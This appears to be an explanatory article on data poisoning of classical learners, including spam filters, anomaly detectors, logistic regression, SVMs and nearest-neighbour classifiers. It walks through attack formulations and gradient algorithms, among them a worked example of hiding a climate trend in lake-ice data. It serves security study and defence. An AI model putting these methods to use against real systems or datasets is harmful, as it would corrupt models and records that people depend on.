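# Training-data poisoning of supervised learners: support vector machines, matrix-factorisation recommenders and influence functions

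## What is training-data poisoning, and what can the attacker do?

Training-data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system in which the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting model serves the attacker's ends. Theorists began to analyse learning from maliciously corrupted examples in the 1980s, and by 2006 security researchers were devising poisoning attacks against real virus detectors. Since 2012, a line of research has treated the choice of poisoned examples as an optimisation problem, which a computer can work on given a mathematical description of the learner.

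Spam filters are an obvious target, because anyone can send them mail. SpamBayes, a free filter popular in the 2000s, learns from messages already labelled as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). It scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in ham, combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message, and files the message as ham, spam or unsure. An organisation might retrain the filter every week on the mail it has received, so a spammer can write part of the training set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using emails full of ordinary English words. The filter's owner correctly labels these emails as spam, but after retraining, the filter associates ordinary words with spam and starts to throw out legitimate mail.

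With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails (about 1%) damaged the filter so much that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker added, because each email held an entire dictionary. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. Another version of the attack uses less text and targets a single message. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered out sends spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. When 300 such emails were added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases, though that figure is rough because the experiment used just twenty target messages.

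### How a learner turns data into a model

In supervised learning the data consist of $n$ examples $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing the example (its features) and $y_i$ is the answer the model should give (its label). A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. The learner, meaning the whole training procedure, then picks the parameters that minimise the average loss plus a penalty:

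$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

The penalty $\Omega$ is the regulariser. It usually grows with the size of the parameters and limits overfitting to the training data. The designer fixes its weight $\lambda$ before training. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses the same objective with a sum in place of the average, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$, and also expresses SpamBayes in this form.

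Three ideas from calculus recur in the study of poisoning. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the training objective with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction of steepest increase and is zero at an unconstrained minimum of a smooth objective. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives and describes the curvature. An objective is convex if it never curves downwards, so any local minimum is also a global one. If it curves strictly upwards, there is at most one minimum, so the training data determine the resulting model. This makes it much easier for an attacker to predict the effect of a change to the data.

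To illustrate with a toy learner, suppose the examples are numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar x$, the model is a single number $\theta$, the loss is $(x_i - \theta)^2$ and the regulariser is $\theta^2$. The gradient is $2(\theta - \bar x) + 2\lambda\theta$, and setting it to zero gives $\hat\theta = \bar x/(1+\lambda)$. The Hessian is $2(1+\lambda)$, which is positive everywhere, so the problem is convex. If an attacker controls one of the $n$ numbers and raises it by 1, the learned parameter moves by $1/\big(n(1+\lambda)\big)$, so the shift is smaller when there are more data or the curvature is greater. The attacker could just as well raise the number by a million, so any sensible account of poisoning has to limit what the attacker may do.

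Practitioners divide their data into three sets. The learner fits its parameters on the training set, the designer compares settings such as $\lambda$ on the validation set, and the test set, used for neither, shows how well the model does on new examples. An attacker can also use a validation set to estimate how much harm a candidate poison would do. This way of training and testing assumes that training data and future data come from the same distribution. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call this assumption stationarity, and a poisoner tries to violate it.

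### The attacker's goal, power and knowledge

A spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap" also attacks the filter, but doesn't interfere with its training. This is called evasion, an attack through the inputs to a finished model. Barreno and colleagues call attacks that influence training *causative* and attacks that only exploit the trained model's mistakes *exploratory*. They describe a causative attack as a game in which the defender first commits to a learning procedure. The attacker, who usually knows which procedure the defender chose, then decides how to corrupt the training data, and perhaps later inputs as well, before training takes place.

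Their taxonomy has two further axes. One separates *integrity* attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted, from *availability* attacks, which get harmless inputs rejected. The other runs from *targeted* attacks on a particular input to *indiscriminate* attacks on a broad class of inputs. In an integrity attack by poisoning, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send the innocent-looking "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur can't tell the two apart, so if it learns to treat the innocent-looking message as legitimate, it lets the spam through.

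These definitions suit detectors, where every error is either a missed attack or a false alarm. They fit some other learners less well. A recommender that predicts film ratings, for example, has no false alarms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) had already widened the definition of availability attacks to cover those that cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless. Under broader definitions that also suit other learners, an availability attack raises the model's error in general, while an integrity (or targeted) attack changes particular predictions, or the standing of particular items, in a direction the attacker has chosen. By these definitions, the attack on the rival's bid is an integrity attack, although Nelson and colleagues classed it as an availability attack because it produces a false alarm.

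The attacker may be able to add examples, change the features of existing ones, or change labels. Huang and colleagues contrast an insertion model, in which the attacker has complete control over a few examples, with an alteration model, in which the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but only slightly. Which model is realistic depends on the application. Insertion fits spam, because spammers can write any message they like but cannot edit other people's mail. Alteration fits network tampering, where the attacker can add traffic to each measurement but cannot create a new time slot. The attacker's budget is the limit on the number of examples or the size of the changes.

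Labels are often the hardest thing for an attacker to control. The SpamBayes experiments labelled every attack email as spam, because users of a small organisation's filter have little reason to mislabel their own mail. But Huang and colleagues point out that some users of large webmail services may be spammers who mislabel mail on purpose.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. Biggio, Corona and colleagues list five things an attacker may know wholly or in part: the training set, the features, the learning algorithm, the parameters it has learned, and the deployed model's answers to queries. Settings such as $\lambda$ also belong on the list, since they affect which model is learned. Security researchers tend to assume a well-informed attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on secrets that may get out. If the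 training set is hidden, an attacker may be able to collect similar data and use this surrogate to plan the attack. How much less effective this makes the attack has to be measured by experiment.

### Work before 2012

The oldest results are limits on how much poisoning any learner can withstand. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, built on a model that Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1985, in which an adversary with unlimited computing power supplies each training example with probability $\beta$. They proved that a learner can keep its error below $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution of the data, only if $\beta < \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For 90% accuracy, the adversary's share of the examples must be below about 9%.

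The proof needs only four possible inputs, $u$, $v$, $w$ and $x$, and two candidate rules. Under rule 1 the positive examples are $u$ and $v$; under rule 2 they are $v$ and $w$. Suppose rule 1 is true, genuine positive examples are $u$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $v$ otherwise, and the adversary always supplies $w$. The learner then receives $u$ with probability $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and $w$ with probability $\beta$. If instead rule 2 is true, $w$ is the rare genuine example and the adversary always supplies $u$, these two probabilities are swapped. They are equal when $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, or $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and both rules then generate the same stream of positive examples. The adversary does the same with the negative examples, with the roles of $u$ and $w$ swapped. No learner can then do better than guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of at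 least $\varepsilon$.

Random label errors are much easier to tolerate. Kearns and Li cite an earlier result that, for some classes of rule, efficient learners can handle random label flips at any rate below one half. The distinction between benign and adversarial noise is still central to the theory, for instance in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). But the 1993 bound is of little use for attacking a particular model, because its adversary succeeds on a specially constructed distribution and the theorem doesn't show which examples to add to a given data set.

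Nelson and colleagues could work out by hand what an attack email against SpamBayes should contain. They observed that putting a word into an attack email does not affect the scores of other words, and that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. The attacker should therefore include every word that might appear in the victim's mail. This argument depends entirely on SpamBayes treating words separately. Even for this filter, the paper left the best attack of limited length to future work.

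Other researchers poisoned anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm at anything else. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector for backbone networks that uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which traffic normally varies, and flags whatever lies too far outside them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can send erratic extra traffic along it for a week beforehand, so that the detector treats large swings on that route as normal. Extra traffic averaging 10% on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. In a more gradual attack, with the volume growing by 5% a week, the chance of evasion reached 50% after three weeks. These schemes for adding traffic were sensible guesses about what would mislead the detector,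 not solutions to an optimisation problem. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) proposed a defence in *Antidote*.

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) derives a provably optimal attack on a detector simple enough to allow one. The detector keeps the mean of its past data and rejects any point further than a radius $r$ from it. The attacker wants it to accept a target point far outside this radius. The best attack is to keep adding points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target, so that the mean drifts that way. If the detector keeps all its data, then after $i$ attack points on top of $n$ original ones the mean has moved by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, so the attacker needs about $147n$ points to shift it by five radii. Practical detectors, however, discard old data. If the detector keeps only $n$ points and uses the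 simplest rule for discarding them, the shift is $i/n$ radii, and $5n$ attack points suffice. If the attacker supplies only a fraction $\nu$ of the incoming data, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii however long the attack goes on. For $\nu = 20\%$, this limit is a quarter of a radius.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, criticised earlier work for tending to rely on heuristics and for lacking a unifying framework. The first criticism is slightly unfair to Kloft and Laskov, whose attack is not a heuristic, but the second is fair. Each attack came from a close study of one system, so an attacker facing a different learner had to start again. There was no general method for computing a good attack on a given learner and data set.

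*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used gradients to find a damaging point to add to the training data of a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. Mei and Zhu then stated the problem for a broad family of learners as a bilevel problem, an optimisation with a second one inside it, in which the attacker chooses the data and the learner fits its parameters in response. In 2016, Li, Wang, Singh and Vorobeychik extended the approach to matrix-factorisation recommenders, which predict the ratings that users have not given. In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less.

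## How does an attacker compute the best change to the training data?

Mei and Zhu express the attacker's wishes as two functions. The *attacker risk* $R_A(\hat\theta)$ measures how far the learned model falls short of what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", for instance, could write down the parameters $\theta^*$ of such a filter and use the squared distance between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$. The *attacker effort* $E_A(D, D_0)$ measures how much the poisoned training set $D$ differs from the original one, $D_0$. It can represent the cost of making the changes or the danger that somebody will notice them. The attacker then has to solve

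$$\min_{D \in \mathbb{D},\;\hat\theta} \; R_A(\hat\theta) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta O_L(D, \theta).$$

This is the bilevel problem, with the learner's minimisation inside the constraint. The set $\mathbb{D}$ contains the training sets the attacker can produce, and $O_L$ is the learner's objective. A budget restricts $\mathbb{D}$, for example to the training sets that differ from $D_0$ in at most ten examples. Effort is instead weighed against risk, so more effort is worthwhile if it reduces the risk enough.

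Availability attacks fit the same form if the risk is minus the model's loss on clean data. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, consider an attacker who adds a fixed number of examples, with labels chosen in advance, to make the loss on the clean training data as large as possible. In an example from *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker instead perturbs the responses in real regression data within a total budget. A formulation is optimistic if it lets the attacker pick the most convenient parameter vector when several minimise the learner's objective equally well. Mei and Zhu's formulation is also optimistic. A strictly convex objective has at most one minimiser, so the attacker then has no such choice.

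### From two problems to one

Finding the best change by trial and error would be slow, because the attacker would have to retrain the learner after each change to see whether it helped, and a data set of 4,601 emails with 57 features each contains more than 260,000 numbers. Bilevel problems are also NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that solves all of them. Mei and Zhu therefore restrict the problem in two ways. The attacker may change only continuous quantities, such as word frequencies, and the learner's objective must be convex and well-behaved enough for the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions to identify its minimum.

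For a smooth objective without constraints, the KKT conditions only require the gradient to be zero. Some learners also have constraints $g_i(\theta) \le 0$ and $h_j(\theta) = 0$. Each constraint then gets a multiplier, $u_i$ or $v_j$, which measures how hard it pushes against the solution. The conditions become

$$\nabla_\theta\Big(O_L + \sum_i u_i g_i + \sum_j v_j h_j\Big) = 0, \quad u_i g_i = 0, \quad g_i \le 0, \quad h_j = 0, \quad u_i \ge 0.$$

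The condition $u_i g_i = 0$ means that the multiplier $u_i$ is zero unless the solution lies on the boundary of the constraint, where $g_i = 0$. Replacing the learner's minimisation with these equations and inequalities gives the attacker a single constrained problem in $D$, $\theta$ and the multipliers. Costa and colleagues make the same replacement but then look for a global solution.

The attacker still needs to know how the learned parameters respond to the data. No formula gives $\hat\theta$ as a function of $D$ for most learners, but the KKT conditions define that function implicitly. Take the unconstrained case and write the learner's gradient as $F(D, \theta) = \nabla_\theta O_L(D, \theta)$. After training, $F = 0$. If the attacker changes the data by a small amount $dD$ and the learner retrains, the parameters move by some $d\theta$ and $F$ is zero again. The two changes in $F$ must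 therefore cancel:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\, d\theta + \frac{\partial F}{\partial D}\, dD = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dD} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial D}, \qquad H = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}.$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the learner's objective. If $F$ is continuously differentiable and $H$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that exactly one smooth function maps data to parameters near the current data set, and that its derivative is the one above. For a learner with constraints, Mei and Zhu stack the KKT equations into one larger $F$, differentiate with respect to the parameters and multipliers together, and keep only the rows for the parameters.

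For the toy learner from the previous section, the Hessian is $2(1+\lambda)$ and the derivative of $F$ with respect to one data point $x_i$ is $-2/n$. The formula therefore gives a shift of $1/\big(n(1+\lambda)\big)$, the same as solving for $\hat\theta$ directly.

By the chain rule, the attacker's objective changes with the data at the rate

$$\nabla_D O_A = \left(\frac{d\hat\theta}{dD}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta R_A + \nabla_D E_A ,$$

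where $O_A = R_A + E_A$. The full table of derivatives $d\hat\theta/dD$ would have some 15 million entries for the 4,601 emails, but the attacker can avoid computing it. It is enough to solve one linear system, $Hv = \nabla_\theta R_A$, with as many unknowns as the model has parameters. The risk part of the gradient is then $-(\partial F/\partial D)^\top v$.

The attack repeats the following steps, starting from $D = D_0$:

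1. Train the learner on the current data $D$ to get $\hat\theta$.
2. Compute $\nabla_\theta R_A$ at $\hat\theta$ and solve $Hv = \nabla_\theta R_A$.
3. Use $v$ to compute $\nabla_D O_A$, and take a step downhill, $D \leftarrow \mathrm{Prj}_{\mathbb{D}}\big(D - \alpha \nabla_D O_A\big)$. The number $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\mathrm{Prj}_{\mathbb{D}}$ replaces the result with the nearest training set that the attacker is able to produce.
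4. Stop if the objective has stopped falling. Otherwise return to step 1.

Mei and Zhu's printed update adds the gradient in step 3. This must be a slip, because adding it would increase the quantity they want to minimise.

Solving for $v$ takes little computation when a model has a few dozen parameters. A large neural network may have billions, which makes the Hessian far too big to store, so researchers use approximations. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the poisoning problem on images of handwritten digits as one test of such an approximation.

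### Logistic regression in full

Logistic regression gives each email a score $w^\top x_i + b$, where $w$ holds a weight for each feature and $b$ is a constant called the bias. It turns scores into probabilities with the function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. If $y_i$ is $1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail, the model gives the correct label the probability $p_i = \sigma\big(y_i(w^\top x_i + b)\big)$. The learner minimises

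$$O_L = -\sum_i \log p_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

To treat the weights and the bias together, let $\theta = (w, b)$ and add a constant feature to each email, $\tilde x_i = (x_i, 1)$. The derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to $\theta$ is $(1-p_i)\,y_i \tilde x_i$, so the KKT condition is

$$F = -\sum_i (1-p_i)\,y_i\,\tilde x_i + \lambda \begin{pmatrix} w \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = 0 .$$

Each email pulls the parameters in the direction $y_i \tilde x_i$ with strength $1 - p_i$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Emails that the model already classifies correctly with confidence therefore have little effect. The regulariser pulls the weights back towards zero, and training ends where these pulls balance. Mei and Zhu's published equations omit the last row, the condition for the bias $b$, although $b$ also changes when the data change.

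Differentiating $F$ once more, with respect to $\theta$ and then with respect to the features of email $i$, gives

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\tilde x_i \tilde x_i^\top + \lambda \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,\tilde x_i w^\top - (1-p_i)\,y_i \begin{pmatrix} I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian always has an inverse here, because every $p_i(1-p_i)$ is positive and so is $\lambda$.

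Now suppose the attacker wants the weights to equal $w^*$. Mei and Zhu take the risk to be $\tfrac12\|w - w^*\|^2$ and the effort to be $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|X - X_0\|^2$, the sum of all the squared changes to the features times a constant that sets their price. The gradient of the risk with respect to $\theta$ is $(w - w^*, 0)$. If $v$ solves $Hv = (w - w^*, 0)$ and $v_w$ is the part of $v$ that belongs to the weights, then

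$$\nabla_{x_i} O_A = (1-p_i)\,y_i\, v_w \;-\; p_i(1-p_i)\,(\tilde x_i^\top v)\, w \;+\; \eta\,(x_i - x_{0,i}).$$

The term in $v_w$ accounts for most of the change to the email. When a weight is higher than the attacker wants, the matching entry of $v_w$ is usually positive, so a downhill step lowers that feature in spam and raises it in legitimate mail, which makes the feature a weaker sign of spam. The middle term arises because changing an email's features also changes how confident the model is about that email, and therefore how strongly the email affects the weights. The last term moves the email back towards its original features.

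The derivative only approximates the effect of changing a training example. Suppose there are two examples with a single feature, $x = 1$ labelled positive and $x = -1$ labelled negative, with no bias and with $\lambda$ set to about 0.538 so that the learned weight is exactly 1. If the attacker moves the positive example from 1 to 1.1, the formula predicts that the weight will rise by 0.0078, but retraining raises it by 0.0060. The two differ because the formula is linear and the true response is curved, so the attack takes many small steps and retrains after each.

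### Two experiments

For logistic regression, Mei and Zhu used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers that mostly record how often particular words and characters occur. Their imaginary attacker wanted the filter to ignore "credit", a word that helps it to recognise spam. To get the target weights $w^*$, they set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email and retrained. This altered data set is already an attack that reaches the target exactly, at an effort of 390. The gradient method also reduced the risk to zero, but at an effort of 232. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail, as the formula would suggest. Erasing the word everywhere takes more effort than necessary, since the attacker only needs to stop it from distinguishing the two classes.

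The other experiment used a support vector machine and 1,600 wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score that Mei and Zhu reduced to good or bad. The attacker wanted it to look as if only alcohol mattered. The target weights came from a second machine, trained to predict whether a wine had more alcohol than average. As a comparison, a naive attack moved every wine just far enough for the target model to classify it with a full margin. Both attacks reached zero risk, the naive one at an effort of 515 and the gradient method at 370. Most of the changes were to the alcohol feature. (A wine affects the learned weights only if it is a support vector, a point on or inside the margin, and the gradient attack makes use of this.)

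The optimised attacks take 41% less effort for the spam filter and 28% less for the wines, but they are compared with crude alternatives and may still require large changes. If the effort reported for the wine attack follows the paper's formula, with the experiment's weight of $\eta = 0.1$, the squared changes add up to 7,400. That is a root-mean-square change of about 2.2 standard deviations per wine, which is large. The attacker could also rewrite the features of every training example, which no real spammer can do, and the features could take any real value, so a word could end up with a negative frequency. The experiments show that the optimisation works, but not how much a realistic attacker could achieve.

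The attacks that the paper's title calls "optimal" may be only locally optimal. Even when the learner's problem is convex in the parameters, the attacker's problem may not be convex in the data, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. Mei and Zhu state that their support vector machine attack is convex and cite their longer technical report for the proof. They offer no such argument for logistic regression, and Costa and colleagues point out that nobody certified the attack on Spambase as globally optimal.

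### Hiding a warming trend

Mei and Zhu's last example is simple enough to solve without gradient descent. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each of the 101 years from 1900 to 2000. Ordinary least squares, which fits the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, gives a slope of about $-0.1$ days a year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by making the slope zero or positive, and may change the recorded numbers of days but not the years. The risk is zero if the attacker succeeds and infinite otherwise, so the attacker looks for the smallest changes that remove the trend.

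The following figures are a calculation from the paper's formulas, taking the slope as exactly $-0.1$. The middle year is 1950, and the fitted slope is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{S}\sum_t (t - 1950)\, y_t, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1900}^{2000} (t-1950)^2 = 85{,}850 .$$

Adding $\delta_t$ days to year $t$ therefore changes the slope by $(t-1950)\,\delta_t / S$, and these contributions must add up to 0.1. The same number of added days has fifty times as much effect in 2000 or 1900 as in 1951, and no effect in 1950.

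If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the least-effort solution is $\delta_t = 0.1\,(t - 1950)$, which changes the value for every year except 1950 a little and tilts the series about its midpoint. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the least-effort solution adds $0.1 \times 85{,}850/50 \approx 172$ days to the value for 2000 and changes no other year.

| | Squared effort | Absolute effort |
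|---|---|---|
| Change to 1900 | −5 days | 0 |
| Change to 1950 | 0 | 0 |
| Change to 2000 | +5 days | +171.7 days |
| Sum of absolute changes | 255 | 171.7 |
| Sum of squared changes | 858.5 | about 29,500 |

The two solutions differ because the two measures count additional days differently. With absolute effort, each day adds the same amount of effort whichever year it goes to and however many days that year has already received, so the attacker puts them all where they tilt the line most. (Taking 172 days off 1900 would tilt the line equally, but the lake was never frozen for that long.) With squared effort, each further day added to the same year takes more effort than the last, so the attacker spreads the changes out in proportion to each year's influence on the slope. Neither measure captures everything that would make an attack conspicuous. Anyone who looked at the data would notice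 an extra 172 days of ice in one year, whereas a shift of at most five days could pass for ordinary variation. An attacker who cares about detection therefore has to choose the effort function with some idea of what the defender will look for.

### Poisoning as teaching

The formulation grew out of *machine teaching*, which Zhu had been studying as a theory of education. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the model designs a training set from which a learner will acquire it, whereas in machine learning the data are given and the learner looks for a model. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs on the order of a thousand randomly drawn examples, or about ten if it can choose which points to have labelled and repeatedly halve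 the interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

Poisoning can be treated as machine teaching with a harmful goal. The target model corresponds to the lesson, the attacker risk to how badly the student has learned it, and the attacker's effort to the teacher's effort. Earlier work on machine teaching could handle only a few specific kinds of learner, and Mei and Zhu regarded the extension to a much broader family as one of their main contributions. Unlike a teacher, who often writes the whole training set, a poisoner usually has to work around existing data.

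The teacher and the attacker both have to know how the learner learns. Suppose the model is $y = \theta x$ and the teacher wants $\theta = 1$. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ is enough. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ to the squared error, and with one example it learns $\hat\theta = xy/(x^2 + \lambda)$. The same example now gives a value that is too small. With $\lambda = 1$, the teacher has to present $y = 2$ instead. If the learner actually uses $\lambda = 2$, it learns $\hat\theta = 2/3$ from that example. In Mei and Zhu's experiments, the attacker always knew such settings.

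### Other learners and other kinds of change

*The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) applies the framework to a learner that uses no labels. Latent Dirichlet allocation sorts the words in a collection of documents into topics. The attack is again a bilevel problem, in which the attacker makes the smallest changes to the documents that will produce the topics he wants readers to see.

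Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked methods that select a model's features. One of them, LASSO, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero and so discards the corresponding features. The absolute value has no derivative at zero, only a range of possible slopes between $-1$ and $1$, and trying them all would require a huge search. Xiao and colleagues observed that the attacker can instead calculate the slope from the gradient of the loss, because the KKT conditions require the penalty to balance that gradient at the optimum. Their linear system for the change in the weights is an approximation for LASSO, because it allows the zero weights to move, whereas a small change in the data normally leaves them at zero.

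They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, with 114 keyword counts as features and 300 files for training. The attacker added files and adjusted their features one file at a time, going back to earlier files as the attack progressed. When poisoned files made up 20% of the training set, LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to about 20%. Ridge regression did slightly better. Feature selection was affected sooner. With less than 5% poison, the features that LASSO ranked highest overlapped with the original top features hardly more than a random selection would. The results were much the same when the attacker had only a surrogate data set from the same source. However, 20% was only 75 poisoned files, and the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against a detector trained on many thousands of files.

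*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies an attacker who misreports recent values of a time series to distort a forecast, for example of the price of natural gas. The forecaster uses a fixed autoregressive model, known to the attacker, that predicts each value from the few before it. The false values change the model's inputs and not its training data, so despite the paper's title, this is evasion by the usual definitions. The best attack is also easier to compute, because the forecasts of a fixed linear model depend linearly on its inputs. With a squared-error risk and simple limits on the changes, the attacker only has to solve a standard convex problem.

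Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, later dealt with the case in which the learner trains on the altered series. They imagine the owner of a company who shifts profits between quarters so that a prospective buyer will fit a model that forecasts high earnings. If the buyer predicts each quarter from the previous two, the profit for the third quarter occurs in three training examples, once as the answer and twice as a feature, and the attacker cannot alter these occurrences separately. The attacker therefore uses the chain rule. The implicit function theorem gives the derivative of the parameters with respect to the training examples, as before, and the attacker multiplies it by the derivative of the examples with respect to the original series. The same multiplication works for other kinds of preprocessing, so an attacker can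 reuse the derivative for one learner with many transformations.

Gradient methods don't work for changes that cannot be made gradually, such as switching a label from spam to not spam. For attackers who can only flip labels, Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, therefore replaced the bilevel problem with a simpler one. The attacker computes how much each flip would reduce the *target* model's loss on the training data, without retraining the learner. Each flip then has a fixed gain and uses a fixed amount of the attacker's budget, so choosing the best set of flips within that budget is a knapsack problem. For logistic regression, the gain is $-y_i h^*(x_i)$, where $h^*$ is the target model's score. The attack thus flips labels that the target model would get wrong, favouring those with the largest gain relative to the budget they use. Lowering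 the target model's loss makes the learner more likely to arrive at that model but, as Mei and Zhu acknowledge, doesn't guarantee it.

They tried this on 699 breast-cancer records, aiming to reverse the sign of one feature's weight while leaving the others alone. Flipping the selected labels brought the weight close to its target much faster than flipping random ones. The other weights kept their signs, and none moved by more than 0.2.

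The same paper treats an attacker who adds examples from a fixed pool to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example. An added example with a false label causes new points near it to receive that label. Two added examples that are close together affect many of the same points, so each further addition helps the attacker less. Functions with this property of diminishing returns are called submodular. A greedy attacker repeatedly picks the example with the greatest gain per unit of cost. If the attacker then compares the final selection with the best single example and uses the better of the two, the result is guaranteed to be at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{e}$, or 39%, of the best possible. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the greedy attack chose 40 images to add to the training set with the label 1, less than 1% of the data, and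 all 40 were actually 7s. The attack spread them across the region that 7s occupy, except for its sparse edges, where there were few other 7s to affect, and its most crowded parts, where correctly labelled 7s were already close by.

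## How can one added point damage a support vector machine?

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by putting the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. Suppose the data lie on a line, with the negative examples at −1 and the positive ones at +1. The boundary is then at 0. If an attacker adds one point at 0.5 and labels it negative, the closest points of opposite classes are at 0.5 and 1, so the boundary moves to 0.75. The SVM then mislabels any positive example between 0 and 0.75.

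This is a *hard-margin* SVM, which has to classify every training point correctly. Real classes usually overlap, so practitioners use a *soft-margin* SVM, which tolerates mistakes at a price. The score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ gives the predicted label by its sign, and training minimises

$$\frac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

The terms in the sum are hinge losses. A point has no hinge loss if $y_i f(x_i)$ is at least 1, and otherwise its loss is the amount by which it falls short. The strip where the score lies between −1 and 1 is the margin. Its width is $2/\|w\|$, so the first term favours a wide margin, while $C$ sets the price of violating it. (A large $C$ corresponds to a small $\lambda$ in the earlier notation.)

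The KKT conditions for this problem give each training point a *dual weight* $\alpha_i$, with

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

No dual weight can exceed $C$, because the hinge loss has a constant slope once a point violates the margin. The quantity $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$ divides the training points into three groups:

- *Margin support vectors* lie exactly on the edge of the margin ($g_i = 0$), and their dual weights are normally between 0 and $C$.
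- *Error vectors* lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary ($g_i < 0$), and their dual weights equal $C$.
- *Reserve points* lie safely beyond the margin ($g_i > 0$). Their dual weights are zero, and removing one leaves the boundary where it was.

Training and prediction use the features only through inner products such as $x_i^\top x$. A kernel $K(x_i, x)$ is an inner product in some larger feature space. Replacing the original inner products with a kernel lets the machine learn a curved boundary without computing coordinates in that larger space. The score becomes $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b$. The linear kernel is the ordinary inner product. The RBF kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\|x_i - x\|^2)$, equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the points move apart.

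### Why the cap is not enough

Soft margins make the attack on the line much harder. With ten examples at −1, ten at +1 and $C = 1$, adding a negative point at 0.5 leaves the boundary at 0, because one margin violation raises the objective less than narrowing the margin would. But an attacker who can put the point anywhere can still increase its influence by moving it farther out. The cap limits the point's dual weight to 1, but its contribution to $w$ is $\alpha_c y_c x_c$, which grows with the distance $x_c$.

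The KKT conditions imply that as the attacker's point moves right, the dual weights of the genuine examples rise to compensate, and the boundary stays at 0 until the point reaches 18. At that position, the weights of all ten positive examples have reached the cap. When the point is at 18.5, the boundary is at +1, and when the point is at 19 or beyond, the machine labels everything negative. With $m$ examples in each class instead of ten, the boundary starts to move when the point passes $2(m-1)$, which is 1,998 for a thousand examples per class.

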